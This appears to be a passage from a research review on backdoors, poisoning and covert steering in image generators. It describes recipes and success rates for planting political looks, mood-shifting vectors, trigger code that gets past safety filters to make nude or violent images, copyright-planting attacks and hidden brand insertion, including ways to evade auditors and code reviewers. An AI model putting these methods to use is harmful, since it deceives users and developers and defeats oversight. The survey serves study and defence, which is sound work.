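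People who use image generators often make several pictures and keep one, so they may reject the attacker's choice without knowing it. Suppose a user makes four pictures of a president writing and would rather not have the bald man in the red tie. If each picture has a 64.6% chance of showing him, the chance that all four do is about 17%, or somewhat more if some prompts trigger the backdoor more reliably than others. A user with a definite preference can therefore usually avoid him, and the attack works best on people who don't care how the president looks.

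Further checks support the method in general, but they used the doctor and Einstein backdoors, not the president one. When the team mixed the 400 poisoned pictures into a fine-tuning set of 200,000 (0.2%), the bias rate stayed well above the clean model's. Training a backdoored model further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures lowered the rate, and more pictures lowered it further, but it never fell to the clean model's level.

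The third check compared people's counts with those of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures and did the counting in all these tests. On 500 images, people found a dark-skinned doctor in 89.0% and LLaVA in 87.4%. For Einstein's top hat, both counted 73.4%, but they disagreed on about one image in ten, and the disagreements cancelled out. The 64.6% for the president rests on LLaVA's answers to two questions, one about baldness and one about the tie, and people didn't check those answers.

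The experiment shows that an attacker can attach a particular look to a political office. The team chose harmless examples, and a bald man in a red tie carries little political meaning. Naseh and colleagues suggest that someone could use the same method to favour a party or a politician, to misrepresent a nationality, or to make students look unhappy. The hijacked LoRAs of Chen and colleagues could presumably add a party's symbol instead of a logo, but a symbol is far easier to notice than a tie.

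### Changing the mood of a picture

A suspicious person could name and count all of these looks. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to manipulate images without any such fixed mark. Their attack makes scenes more negative or more positive, and the change takes a different form each time. For example, a woman's smile becomes a serious expression, or the street behind a row of cars becomes crowded and worn.

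To find out what "more negative" means to the text encoder, the team asked GPT-4 for 200 neutral sentences about everyday scenes with people, and for a negative version of each. GPT-4 could only add adjectives in front of nouns, so a picnic in a park became a chaotic picnic in an untidy park. The encoder φ turned all the sentences into vectors, and the team averaged the differences:

d = (1/N) Σ [φ(negative version) − φ(neutral version)]

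Averaging mostly cancels out details particular to one sentence, such as the picnic, and leaves a direction, d. Adding d to the vectors of a new prompt makes the resulting picture gloomier. Restricting the changes to adjectives mattered because when GPT-4 rewrote the sentences freely, their structure changed too, and the averaged direction distorted the images.

The same d was too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. So the team trained a small network, m, that reads the prompt's vectors v and decides how much of each entry of d to use:

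v′ = v + m(v) ⊙ d

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network is trained on the same 200 pairs to reproduce the difference within each pair. It sits between the text encoder and the denoiser and changes neither, so anyone who controls the software that runs the generator can add it without retraining the generator.

The team tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people. They used LLaVA to compare each altered picture with the unaltered one from the same prompt and starting noise. LLaVA rated the altered picture more negative in 80.2% of cases and more positive in 12.8%. With the positive direction, 83.7% came out more positive. The negative direction also worked on subjects it hadn't been trained on, making 95.1% of animal pictures gloomier.

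Adding negative adjectives to the user's prompt succeeded more often than the attack, at 89.1%, but changed the images more. Their CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.74, compared with 0.88 for the attack's images, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack's higher similarity may matter less in practice than in the paper, because a user never sees the original.

The results for newer models are less clear. On SDXL, the negative direction made pictures of people more negative in 35.1% of cases and more positive in 33.4%. Huang, Jin and colleagues explain the second figure by SDXL's tendency to draw cheerful pictures, since the judge, LLaVA, also chose "more positive" 46.9% of the time in a control test with no attack. But the two pictures in each control pair were identical, so the 46.9% can only be judging error, which makes the SDXL figures for people hard to interpret. LLaVA made the same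 kind of mistake on 21% of identical pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but this casts less doubt on that model's 80.2% result. On FLUX, about 65% of pictures became more negative, but 34% became more positive, so a propagandist would often get the opposite of what they wanted.

The team also showed 24 people 20 pairs of pictures each, with an original next to an altered version. When asked which picture was more likely to contain an implanted bias, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and otherwise weren't sure. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. So people could notice the difference in mood without recognising it as tampering. However, they saw the two pictures side by side, and a user with only one picture has nothing to compare it with.

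All these measurements concern mood. Huang, Jin and colleagues show examples of the same method giving pictures a cultural, religious or gender slant, but report no success rates for them. The mood attack itself isn't very political, because it darkens every picture and so doesn't favour anyone. It becomes political when someone applies it only to chosen users or subjects.

In the paper's scenario, a provider gives users in developed countries images with a positive tone and users in developing countries gloomier ones from the same prompts. The provider could tell the groups apart by IP address. The manipulation would then depend on who is asking rather than on a trigger word in the prompt, so an auditor testing from the wrong country would find nothing.

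### When the provider does the steering

A company that runs a hosted image generator can slant its pictures without poisoning data or editing the model's weights, because every request passes through the company's software first. In many commercial services, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and users usually can't turn this off. Programmers who connect to the service can see the rewritten prompt, but people who use the website can't.

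Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday things, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without naming a place. They then submitted it in 31 combinations of language and country, such as asking in Italian for a living room in Italy. That made 8,960 prompts per system.

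Each prompt's score is 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are vectors representing its two rewritten versions, with and without the country. A higher score means the rewriting moves the country further from the system's default. The United States was closest to the default, while non-Western and non-English-speaking places were much further from it.

Some distance is reasonable, since a living room in Italy should look different from one in Japan. The second measure was meant to separate reasonable differences from caricature. It combines the share of added words that are distinctive of one country with the share of the 280 prompts that contain at least one of that country's ten most distinctive words. A high score means the rewriting keeps using the same few words whether the prompt is about housing, policing or religion. Non-Western countries scored high on this measure too, and the researchers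 recognised familiar stereotypes in the words.

The image model may produce the same stereotypes on its own, so these findings don't prove that the rewriting causes the stereotypes in the finished pictures. To test this, Urman and colleagues ran the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions through two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, keeping everything else the same. They found that the rewriting did add stereotypes. They ran this test only in English, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so the causal claim is firmer for those countries than for the rest.

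The audit also found political filtering that is easier to notice, because users know when a service has refused. Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt, but DALL·E 3 failed to produce one for 152 prompts and GPT Image 1.5 for 105, even after up to five retries. The refusals made up less than 2% of the prompts and disproportionately affected political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

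Together, these results show that hosted services alter requests without showing users the changes, that this can change what appears in the pictures, and that two of the three services handled political subjects unevenly. They don't show that anyone meant to influence users. A language model that learned its associations with Italy from the web would produce the same pattern, and so would a cautious safety team. None of the results involves a provider promoting a party or a leader.

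The audit does show that the means are already in place. *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, a 2025 paper on how built-in instructions affect demographic bias, reproduces the instructions of two open models, SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image. SANA1.5's instructions include a request for an enhanced prompt with detailed visual descriptions. It would take a provider a minute to add a sentence about how to portray a certain group. This would not change the model's weights, so someone who inspected only the weights would find nothing.

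The same method can also reduce bias. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had a language model rewrite prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and got more varied and less biased pictures without changing the generators. It worked best on vague requests. With elaborate prompts, the result sometimes departed from what the user wanted. This fits the formula at the start, since a detailed prompt leaves fewer gaps to fill. Users can therefore partly defend themselves against all the attacks in this section by specifying details, such as the president's hair and tie, that an attacker could otherwise choose.

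### Do such pictures change what people think?

Naseh and colleagues left the effect on users' beliefs to future work, and Huang, Jin and colleagues measured only how negative a picture seemed. The claim that a tampered generator could shift opinion therefore depends on experiments that other researchers ran for other purposes.

The closest evidence on whether these uses could shift opinion comes from *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024). The researchers first measured demographic bias in unmodified SDXL. Of 10,000 images for "a photo of a person", 65% showed men, 47% showed white people and 3% showed Asian people. For "terrorist", the most common result was a Middle Eastern person, and no image showed a white person. They then ran preregistered randomised experiments in which people saw either an inclusive or a non-inclusive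 set of AI-generated faces. The inclusive faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and the non-inclusive ones increased them. Telling people that the faces were AI-generated made no significant difference.

This supports the worry about tampering because it shows that the mix of people in a set of generated pictures, which these attacks change, can affect viewers. It also suggests that knowing a picture was machine-generated does little to protect them.

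AlDahoul and colleagues also showed how easily someone can change the mix of races and genders a model draws. They trained 12 LoRAs, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and had the software pick one at random for each image, in whatever proportions the user wanted. The model then drew all groups about equally often, even for words such as "intelligent" and "criminal" that the training hadn't covered. The technique sets P(f | y) openly, at the user's request, whereas an attacker would set it secretly. The direction of the change doesn't distinguish the technique from an attack, since two of Naseh and colleagues' backdoors, the female professor and the dark-skinned doctor, go against stereotypes and, judging by AlDahoul and colleagues' results, might make viewers less biased.

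But the experiment measured stereotypes about groups, not opinions about a candidate or a policy. People also hold political opinions for reasons that have little to do with pictures, such as party loyalty. An effect on stereotypes is some evidence, though not very strong, for an effect on political opinions.

Viewers' opinions may not shift in the direction the pictures suggest, either. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated job candidates and then saw profiles with real faces, retouched versions of them, or eight AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Those who had seen the AI faces gave lower ratings to identical real candidates, who looked worse by comparison. If a propagandist used a backdoor to make a leader look impressive, voters might similarly think less of the leader when they saw them in person.

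The retouched faces are perhaps more relevant to covert tampering, because someone who tampers with a model in secret has to keep the change small. Retouching had almost no effect. The average hireability rating was 5.26 in both the retouched and unretouched groups, and the average trustworthiness ratings were 5.23 and 5.22. The AI faces were a far larger change. In an earlier part of the study, people had rated them 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, and the real faces 2.99. This is one study of one kind of judgement, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But it suggests a difficulty for the attacker, since the changes most likely to sway people are also the ones they are most likely to notice.

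There is more evidence that slanted text can shift opinion. Naseh and colleagues cite two studies, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues and by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which people who used a writing assistant with a built-in opinion shifted their own views. A tampered image generator is similar because its slant also arrives through a tool that people use for their own purposes. However, a visual detail such as a red tie only hints at an opinion that a sentence could state directly.

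*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments about policies, some with a label that named an AI as the author. As with faces, it found no evidence that the label changed how persuasive the arguments were. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, and the result held among the 1,515 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who didn't.

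*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI systems had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a petition. We can't assume that pictures have similar effects, because a chatbot, unlike a picture, can argue and answer objections. According to the paper, effects on attitudes and behaviour also don't always match, so evidence that slanted pictures change attitudes towards a politician wouldn't show that they change votes.

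An experiment could partly settle whether a political backdoor shifts opinion. Researchers would give some people a generator with the backdoor and others a clean one, let both groups make pictures for a few weeks, and then ask about their opinions. But the experiment would have to be large. If the effect were a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter in a close election, the researchers would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

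### Why hide it, if anyone can make propaganda openly?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a propagandist would use a backdoor. Naseh and colleagues paid Midjourney two to three cents per picture. For the price of the poisoned data, the propagandist could make about 500 pictures showing exactly the politician and message they want, and post them where the right people will see them. A backdoor produces vaguer pictures, and the attacker doesn't choose when they appear or know who will see them.

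The usual reply is that a backdoor spreads slanted pictures through people who don't know they are taking part. An open campaign needs accounts to spread its pictures, and a platform can close any it finds. A slanted picture from a tampered model might instead appear in a teacher's slides or a local group's newsletter. It would have the credibility of whoever shared it, and that person could honestly deny any political motive. There would be no repeated image to search for and no network of accounts to trace.

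How useful this is to an attacker depends on how often people set off the trigger, and the evidence suggests they do so less often than the description of the trigger words as "common" implies. "President" and "writing" are ordinary words, but hardly anyone asks for a picture of a president writing. To test their backdoors on real prompts, Naseh and colleagues searched a collection of millions of Midjourney prompts and another that accompanies 14 million Stable Diffusion images. Prompts with both trigger words were so scarce that they had GPT-4 write all the ones they used.

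If one in 10,000 of the 40.2 million images made with DreamShaper had come from a prompt with both words, which is probably generous, there would be about 4,000 pictures of presidents writing. With the backdoor, about 2,100 more of them would show the chosen look than without it. That is about four times as many pictures as the attacker could buy openly for the same money, but the attacker would first need one of the most popular models in the world, and most generated pictures are seen only by the person who made them.

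A single very common trigger, such as "boy" in Suri and colleagues' Nike test, would affect far more pictures but also be easier to notice. So for an outsider with a political aim, open propaganda usually seems a better use of money, and a backdoor makes sense mainly when the source of the pictures has to stay hidden.

That conclusion doesn't apply to a provider, or to a government that can put pressure on one. A provider already has users, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a file. It can rewrite every vague request on a chosen subject at almost no cost, and stop at any time without leaving a tampered model for someone to examine.

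## What security harms follow besides propaganda?

Unlike propaganda, other misuses of a tampered generator don't depend on changing viewers' minds, and they often harm the people who run or train the model. Researchers have demonstrated some of these misuses, such as phishing with the PoisonLoRA attack, and only described others.

### Forbidden images through altered code

Lin and colleagues warn that someone could use a backdoor to get past a safety filter and generate offensive images for illegal purposes. Experiments have confirmed this for tampered weights, including the hidden functions that Chen and colleagues built into LoRAs. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that an attacker can instead change the model's code and leave all the original weights unchanged.

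A downloaded model consists of weights and of code that determines what the computer does with them. An architectural backdoor adds one small step to that code, inside the text encoder:

h becomes h + T · s

Here h is the encoder's vector at one of its layers, and T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and otherwise nearly 0. The attacker prepares the fixed vector s in advance by averaging the difference between the encoder's vectors for prompts that mention the forbidden content and similar prompts that don't. Huang, Jin and colleagues found their direction for gloomier pictures in much the same way. Without the trigger, the model calculates what the original would, so the side effects that Chen and Zhu found in a retrained encoder shouldn't occur.

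Briglia and colleagues tested the attack on three generators, once with nudity as the target and once with violence. All the prompts described harmless scenes. They used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each generated image contained the target.

| Generator | Nudity, 10,481 everyday captions | Violence, same captions | Nudity, 463 prompts from a security test | Violence, same prompts |
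|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 27.0% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 52.4% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| FLUX-1 | 90.5% | 91.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% |

Without the trigger, the rates were below 1% for the everyday captions and at most 7.8% for the security prompts. The paper reports an increase of more than 85 percentage points for FLUX-1 on every set of prompts, but on the smallest set, of 44 prompts, nudity rose by only 61 points.

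Unlike Hydra, the attack worked better on newer models. Briglia and colleagues suggest that the additional, more capable text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 amplifies the shift. That may be right, but the three models also differ in many other ways.

A backdoored model puts people who build services on it at risk, along with their users. A prompt filter wouldn't catch the attack because the prompt would look harmless, so the service would have to check the finished images. Ordinary further training wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it doesn't change the code that detects the trigger.

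Unlike the others, this attack requires the victim to run the uploader's code. Loading software may ask for permission first, but models from large companies need the same permission, so the request is hardly a warning. People who load only a weights file into their existing software do not run the uploader's code, which probably protects most people who download LoRAs.

Reading the code doesn't help much either. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and tampered versions of the code for two models that interpret pictures, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, and most preferred the tampered versions. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. The reviewers saw only the relevant files, which made the task easier than checking a whole download. The team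 also built an automatic detector. It flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs on BLIP, with a false positive rate of 9.9%, and all of them on Qwen3-VL, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. They didn't test the detector on the image generators.

### Planting a copy in order to sue

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by a copyright owner on a model's developer. The owner wants the model to reproduce a protected picture so that they can sue for infringement. The developer has kept the picture out of the training data, so the owner supplies it in pieces.

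An attack called SilentBadDiffusion can make a text-to-image model reproduce a protected picture it was not trained on. Suppose the picture shows a fox in a yellow raincoat on an old bicycle. One AI model lists the main elements and another cuts them out. An image generator then paints a new scene around each element, so the raincoat might hang in a shop window and the bicycle lean against a barn. Each scene gets an accurate caption that describes its element in a fixed phrase, and a copy-detection program rejects any scene that looks too much like the original. After the target model is trained on the remaining scenes, a prompt that combines all the phrases can make it reassemble the picture.

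In the main tests, Wang, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as a copy if the detection program gave it a similarity above 0.5. They averaged the results over 20 protected pictures. With 118 poisoned scenes among 5,000 clean pictures, 25.2% of the images were copies. The rate fell to 15.7% with 10,000 clean pictures and to 1.1% with 60,000.

A rate of 1.1% would make most backdoors useless, but someone looking for evidence needs only one good copy. At that rate, 400 attempts would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one. This assumes the rate is the same for every protected picture, but the average may include some that the model never reproduced.

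The paper's title comes from a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. When one training picture in ten was poisoned, the share of generated images that copied Pokémon pictures rose from 8.6% with version 1.1 to 32.9% with version 1.4. Better models are better at combining the elements of a prompt, and the attack exploits this ability. But the five versions share one design, so the trend may not hold for current generators.

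The attack failed completely with only six poisoned scenes among 10,000 clean pictures. In *ME*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) put more elements into each scene, and one version of their attack reached a 12.7% success rate with six poisoned scenes.

Getting the scenes into a large dataset is harder than the paper implies. Wang, Shen and colleagues suggest buying expired web addresses and changing both the pictures and the captions, but the new owner of an address can't change the published captions. SilentBadDiffusion needs particular phrases in those captions, so it better suits an attacker who uploads a complete dataset for others to fine-tune on.

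The legal part of the plan is untested. The paper assumes that clear evidence of copying makes a lawsuit likely to succeed, but a similarity score isn't a legal finding, and a court might look unfavourably on a plaintiff who had planted the pieces. *CopyrightShield* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes such attacks as still in the research phase.

### Passing a backdoor on to other systems

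Developers increasingly train classifiers partly on generated images, because collecting and labelling real ones is expensive. A tampered generator might therefore introduce backdoors into classifiers that the attacker never accesses. Two experiments have tested this, with nearly opposite results.

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, applied a classic attack on classifiers to Stable Diffusion. In the original attack, the attacker puts a small mark on pictures of various things and labels them all "garbage truck", so a classifier trained on them learns to call anything with the mark a garbage truck. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on such a collection and asked it for garbage trucks. When 10% of the training pictures were poisoned, 54% of the generated images had the mark and showed something else, 19% showed a garbage truck with the mark, and 26%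 were normal. The mark was more common in the generated images than in the training pictures with the same caption.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, most of the marked images did show a garbage truck. The generator had in effect corrected many of the false labels. As a defence, a developer could therefore train a generator on a suspicious dataset, then train the classifier on the generator's images instead of the originals. In one test this cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 0.65%. The rate fell in all 18 combinations of dataset, mark and poisoning level.

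The defence is less reliable than the paper's summary suggests, though. Pan, Yao and colleagues report attack success rates below 2% when 1% of the pictures were poisoned, but this holds for only four of the six combinations at that level. In the other two, the attack still succeeded 30% and 48% of the time. The classifiers also lost 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on normal pictures.

The generated pictures may be more useful than the originals for detecting a poisoned collection, because the mark is more common in the generated ones. In the largest improvement, a detector's score rose from 0.55 on the original pictures to 0.80 on the generated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

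Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, designed an attack to reach classifiers through the generator, which was not the attacker's aim in the previous experiment. They put a faint pattern on every training picture of a golf ball, left the labels correct, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. When asked for a golf ball, the model then produced one with the pattern. They trained a classifier on an equal mix of generated and real pictures. When they added the pattern to pictures of other things, the classifier labeled them golf balls 63.7% of the time with one pattern and 46.5% with another.

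The victim would have little reason to be suspicious, because the generator would appear to have improved the classifier. The backdoored classifiers were right about 85% of the time on normal pictures, compared with 82.4% for a classifier trained without generated pictures and 86.5% for one trained with pictures from a clean generator.

The two results probably differ because of the marks. If a picture already shows a garbage truck, a classifier can learn the category without relying on a mark. Lu and colleagues used patterns from earlier attacks designed to work with correct labels, and put them on every picture of the target category. In a test with a small generator trained from scratch, marking only half of those pictures reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 76.3% for the strongest pattern and from 72.2% to 14.1% for another.

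The Stable Diffusion experiments used only ten categories of everyday things, and the pattern was slightly stronger in the final test than in the training pictures. Lu and colleagues mention medical classification as a field that uses generated pictures, but didn't test it.

### Backdoors as proof of ownership

A model's owner can also plant a backdoor in it for their own protection. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a secret prompt produces a chosen picture, such as a QR code. If the owner suspects that a commercial service runs on a copy of the model, they can enter the prompt and see whether the QR code appears, without access to the weights. This watermark is a fixed-image backdoor with a secret trigger, and it has the same side effects as a malicious one. Without a penalty on changes to the weights,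 the model gradually lost the ability to generate detailed pictures.

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such marks last in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a threshold that would wrongly flag about one innocent model in a million. The test initially detected the mark of Zhao and colleagues 87.9% of the time, but never detected it after 800 steps of further training on celebrity portraits. The mark from *SleeperMark* (2024), a later method designed to survive fine-tuning, was still detected 98.4% of the time after 2,000 steps. An attacker's backdoor built the same way would presumably also survive fine-tuning.

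Both watermarks are easier to destroy on purpose than by accident. Their secret prompts contain odd words that a language model can pick out, which could help a thief find the watermark. For SleeperMark, a change to the weights aimed at the watermark noticeably damaged it at one-thirtieth the size that a random change needed.

Qi and colleagues propose a watermark that needs no trigger. They train the generator so that its pictures for ordinary prompts, such as "cat", differ slightly in a way that only the owner's private classifier can recognise. They prove that the watermark survives any change to the weights that is smaller than a certain size. To check for it, a trusted authority needs a copy of the suspected model's weights, which the operator of a hosted service is unlikely to hand over voluntarily.

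### Artists who poison their own work

Artists can similarly use *FT-Shield* (2023) to add an invisible mark to their pictures. A model fine-tuned on those pictures picks up the mark, which gives the artists evidence of unlicensed use. Few people would object to this, but there is dispute over tools that interfere with the training itself.

Tools that protect pictures from imitation differ in whom they affect. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) describes how people are encouraged to protect their pictures by "poisoning" them with changes too small to see, so that a model can't learn to imitate them. Glaze has a similar purpose. Nightshade goes further and damages the model for everyone who uses it.

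The case for Nightshade is based on consent. Artists can ask developers not to train on their work, and Wang, Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a procedure for this, but developers can ignore these requests. Nightshade gives them a reason to comply. Artists alter only their own pictures, so a developer who doesn't take them is not harmed.

The argument against a tool that lets artists corrupt image models is that it also harms people who didn't take anyone's work. Someone who uses an open model for a school project gets worse pictures of dogs because of a decision its developer made. A researcher may also download a shared dataset without knowing that it contains pictures whose owners objected. The tool works equally well for people who aren't artists and have other reasons to corrupt a model.

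Much of the disagreement over Nightshade depends on whether training on public pictures without a licence is wrong, a question Getty Images raised in its US suit over Stable Diffusion. Nightshade looks like a protective measure that can also harm third parties if such training is wrong, and more like sabotage if developers are entitled to use the pictures.

Owning the pictures doesn't by itself justify poisoning them, because the attacker in SilentBadDiffusion owns the protected picture too. A better test may be whether the method harms developers who respect the owner's wishes. SilentBadDiffusion clearly does, because it targets developers who left the picture out of their training data. Tools that only prevent imitation don't harm these developers. Nightshade doesn't either if they can tell which pictures they may use, but missing or false licence information in a dataset could lead a careful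 developer to train on poisoned pictures.

Defensive poisoning may mostly hurt small developers, who are rarely the ones artists worry about most, because large developers can afford to remove the poison from their data. Foerster and colleagues' detector found almost every Nightshade picture, and *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) reports undoing roughly 70% to 80% of the measured effect of three anti-imitation tools.

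## How does covert manipulation differ from commercial insertion?

Covert manipulation and advertising don't differ in technique, because someone who can plant a political slant in an image generator can plant a brand the same way. Naseh and colleagues used one program for both the bald president and a boy in a Nike T-shirt, changing only the trigger words and the chosen look. They give only an example picture of the shirt, with no success rate, but Suri and colleagues succeeded with the same logo.

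### Brands hidden by the provider

*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) was designed with advertising in mind. In its scenario, a fast-food company pays a technology company to show its brand whenever a user's prompt contains "burger", and the technology company keeps the branding subtle to avoid a backlash. The technology company has agreed to insert the brand, but the user does not know about the arrangement.

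They built three versions of the attack. The first changes only the tokenizer's output, using a short piece of code that finds the trigger word in the prompt and either adds the brand's name next to it or replaces it with the name. The networks stay unchanged, and the user has in effect asked for a McDonald's burger without knowing it. The second fine-tunes the text encoder on branded pictures with generic captions, so that "burger" comes to mean a McDonald's burger. The third fine-tunes the denoiser on the same pictures. For the fine-tuning, the team collected about 3,000 stock pictures, discarded those with a rival's logo or no logo, and used 250 each of McDonald's burgers, Starbucks coffee and Coca-Cola drinks.

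They tested the attacks on three generators, using ordinary captions that mentioned burgers, coffee or drinks. A CLIP classifier sorted each image into the generic product, the brand, or neither. Separately, a captioning model described each image, and the team counted how often its descriptions named the brand. The table gives the classifier's figure first, with the captioning model's in brackets. The clean rates can be calculated from the increases the paper reports.

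| Generator | Clean model | Tokenizer attack | Text encoder attack | Denoiser attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47.2% (11.8%) | 87.9% (39.4%) | 75.7% (25.0%) |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 69.8% (20.5%) | 68.7% (25.1%) | 59.8% (29.0%) |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 87.5% (34.3%) | 71.4% (17.1%) | 66.8% (7.8%) |

The two measures give very different results. The classifier had only three options, so it may have counted a burger that looked like fast food as McDonald's, which would also explain the high rates for clean models. The captioning model had to keep its description as short as the prompt, so it probably missed some logos. The paper's summary says the attacks increase the brand's presence more than fivefold, but this holds for only two of the nine combinations, both on Stable Diffusion.

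On DeepFloyd-IF, adding the brand's name to the prompt worked better than retraining either network. Vice and colleagues conclude that the generator had already seen these brands in training. Rewriting the prompt may therefore be enough to insert a famous brand.

### Selling a place in the picture

Researchers have also started to design markets in which a provider sells this kind of exposure. *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) lets several advertisers bid for prominence in a single generated image.

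Their method first needs a way to give each product a chosen share of the image. In a transformer-based generator such as FLUX, the words describing product i cause a certain update, Rᵢ, to the unfinished image. The product's current share of all such updates is

pᵢ = ‖Rᵢ‖ / Σ ‖Rⱼ‖

and the software multiplies Rᵢ by sᵢ/pᵢ, where sᵢ is the share the product is supposed to have. Suppose a coffee cup's update has size 3 and a phone's has size 1, and the two should be equal. The software multiplies the cup's update by 2/3 and the phone's by 2, so both have size 2 and the total is still 4. It also adds instructions to the prompt about which product the viewpoint should favour.

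The provider then needs to estimate what this exposure is worth. One AI model describes how each product appears in an image, and another scores it on prominence, how recognisable the brand is, how well it fits the scene, and whether the scene shows what the product is for. The average score serves as a proxy for the chance that a viewer would click. Over 1,000 images, it had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of ten trained people.

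The auction then chooses among 19 ways of dividing the image, plus the option of showing no advertising. Each layout k gets the score

S(k) = βₖ + Σ wᵢ qᵢₖ bᵢₖ

where qᵢₖ is the expected click score of advertiser i in that layout and bᵢₖ is what the advertiser bids per unit of it. The provider sets the weights w and the offsets β in advance to maximise its revenue. The layout with the highest score wins, and each advertiser pays for the loss that its presence causes the others.

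For example, suppose all the weights are 1 and the offsets are 0. Layout A is worth 6 to the coffee brand and 1 to the phone brand, and layout B is worth 2 and 4. Layout A wins by 7 to 6. Without the coffee brand, the phone brand would have got layout B, worth 4 to it instead of 1, so the coffee brand pays 3. The phone brand pays nothing, because the coffee brand would have got layout A anyway. Neither can lower its price by bidding dishonestly, since the price depends only on the other's bid.

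In tests, the correlation between a product's intended share and its click score was 0.72, compared with 0.22 for simply requesting those shares in the prompt. The bidders were simulated, with randomly drawn valuations, so the revenue figures show only that the auction can work in principle.

The score adds up what the advertisers would pay. It has no term for the user, so an advertisement that spoils the picture for the user lowers a layout's score only if it also lowers the expected clicks. The auction, as Su and colleagues describe it, also has no step for telling the user who paid.

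*BrandFusion* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) does something similar for video by rewriting prompts. Advertisers pay the provider to register their brands. When a user submits a prompt, language models choose a suitable brand, plan where to put it, rewrite the prompt and critique the result. For example, they might add a BMW parked beside the pavement to a request for a woman walking her dog in a park. If the video model hasn't learned the brand, the provider trains a LoRA on 100 synthetic videos, with the brand's name as the trigger word.

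With Google's Veo 3, the brand was recognisable in 94.7% of videos, compared with 72.2% when the team just added the brand's name to the end of the prompt. An AI judge scored the placement 4.7 out of 5 for how natural it looked, compared with 2.8 for the simpler method.

Zhu and colleagues contrast BrandFusion with BAGM and Silent Branding, which they criticise for operating without users' awareness. But BrandFusion also changes the user's prompt and tries to make brands blend in, and its plan doesn't include a label. Without one, it would match what Vice and colleagues describe as an attack.

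### What image services sell today

Companies that run image services have so far been more cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* announced a visual advertising format for ChatGPT, which the company says reaches 1.2 billion people a week. The ads appear while ChatGPT is making a picture. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the picture, and Plus and Pro subscribers don't see any.

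Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported in November that ads in ChatGPT image generation were live. The headline identifies the ad as an ad, and the ad disappears when the picture is ready. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it would price or target these ads.

Snapchat goes further and sells brands a place in the generated picture itself. Snap (2025) introduced Sponsored AI Lenses, which put users into AI-generated scenes designed around a brand. But users choose the Lens, which is offered to them as sponsored. For its ordinary augmented-reality Lenses, Snap runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays roughly the runner-up's bid. According to Snap's *AR Lenses and AR Filters*, the advertiser pays when the user swipes to the Lens.

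No image service seems to sell hidden placements in the pictures users describe. The same seems true of text. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the main AI assistants in May 2026 and found no publicly documented system that auctions placements inside the generated answer.

*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static from generative advertisements. Static advertisements, such as those ChatGPT shows while users wait, are the same for everyone and leave the platform's own content unchanged. Generative advertisements change the output itself, as DiffAuction and BrandFusion would.

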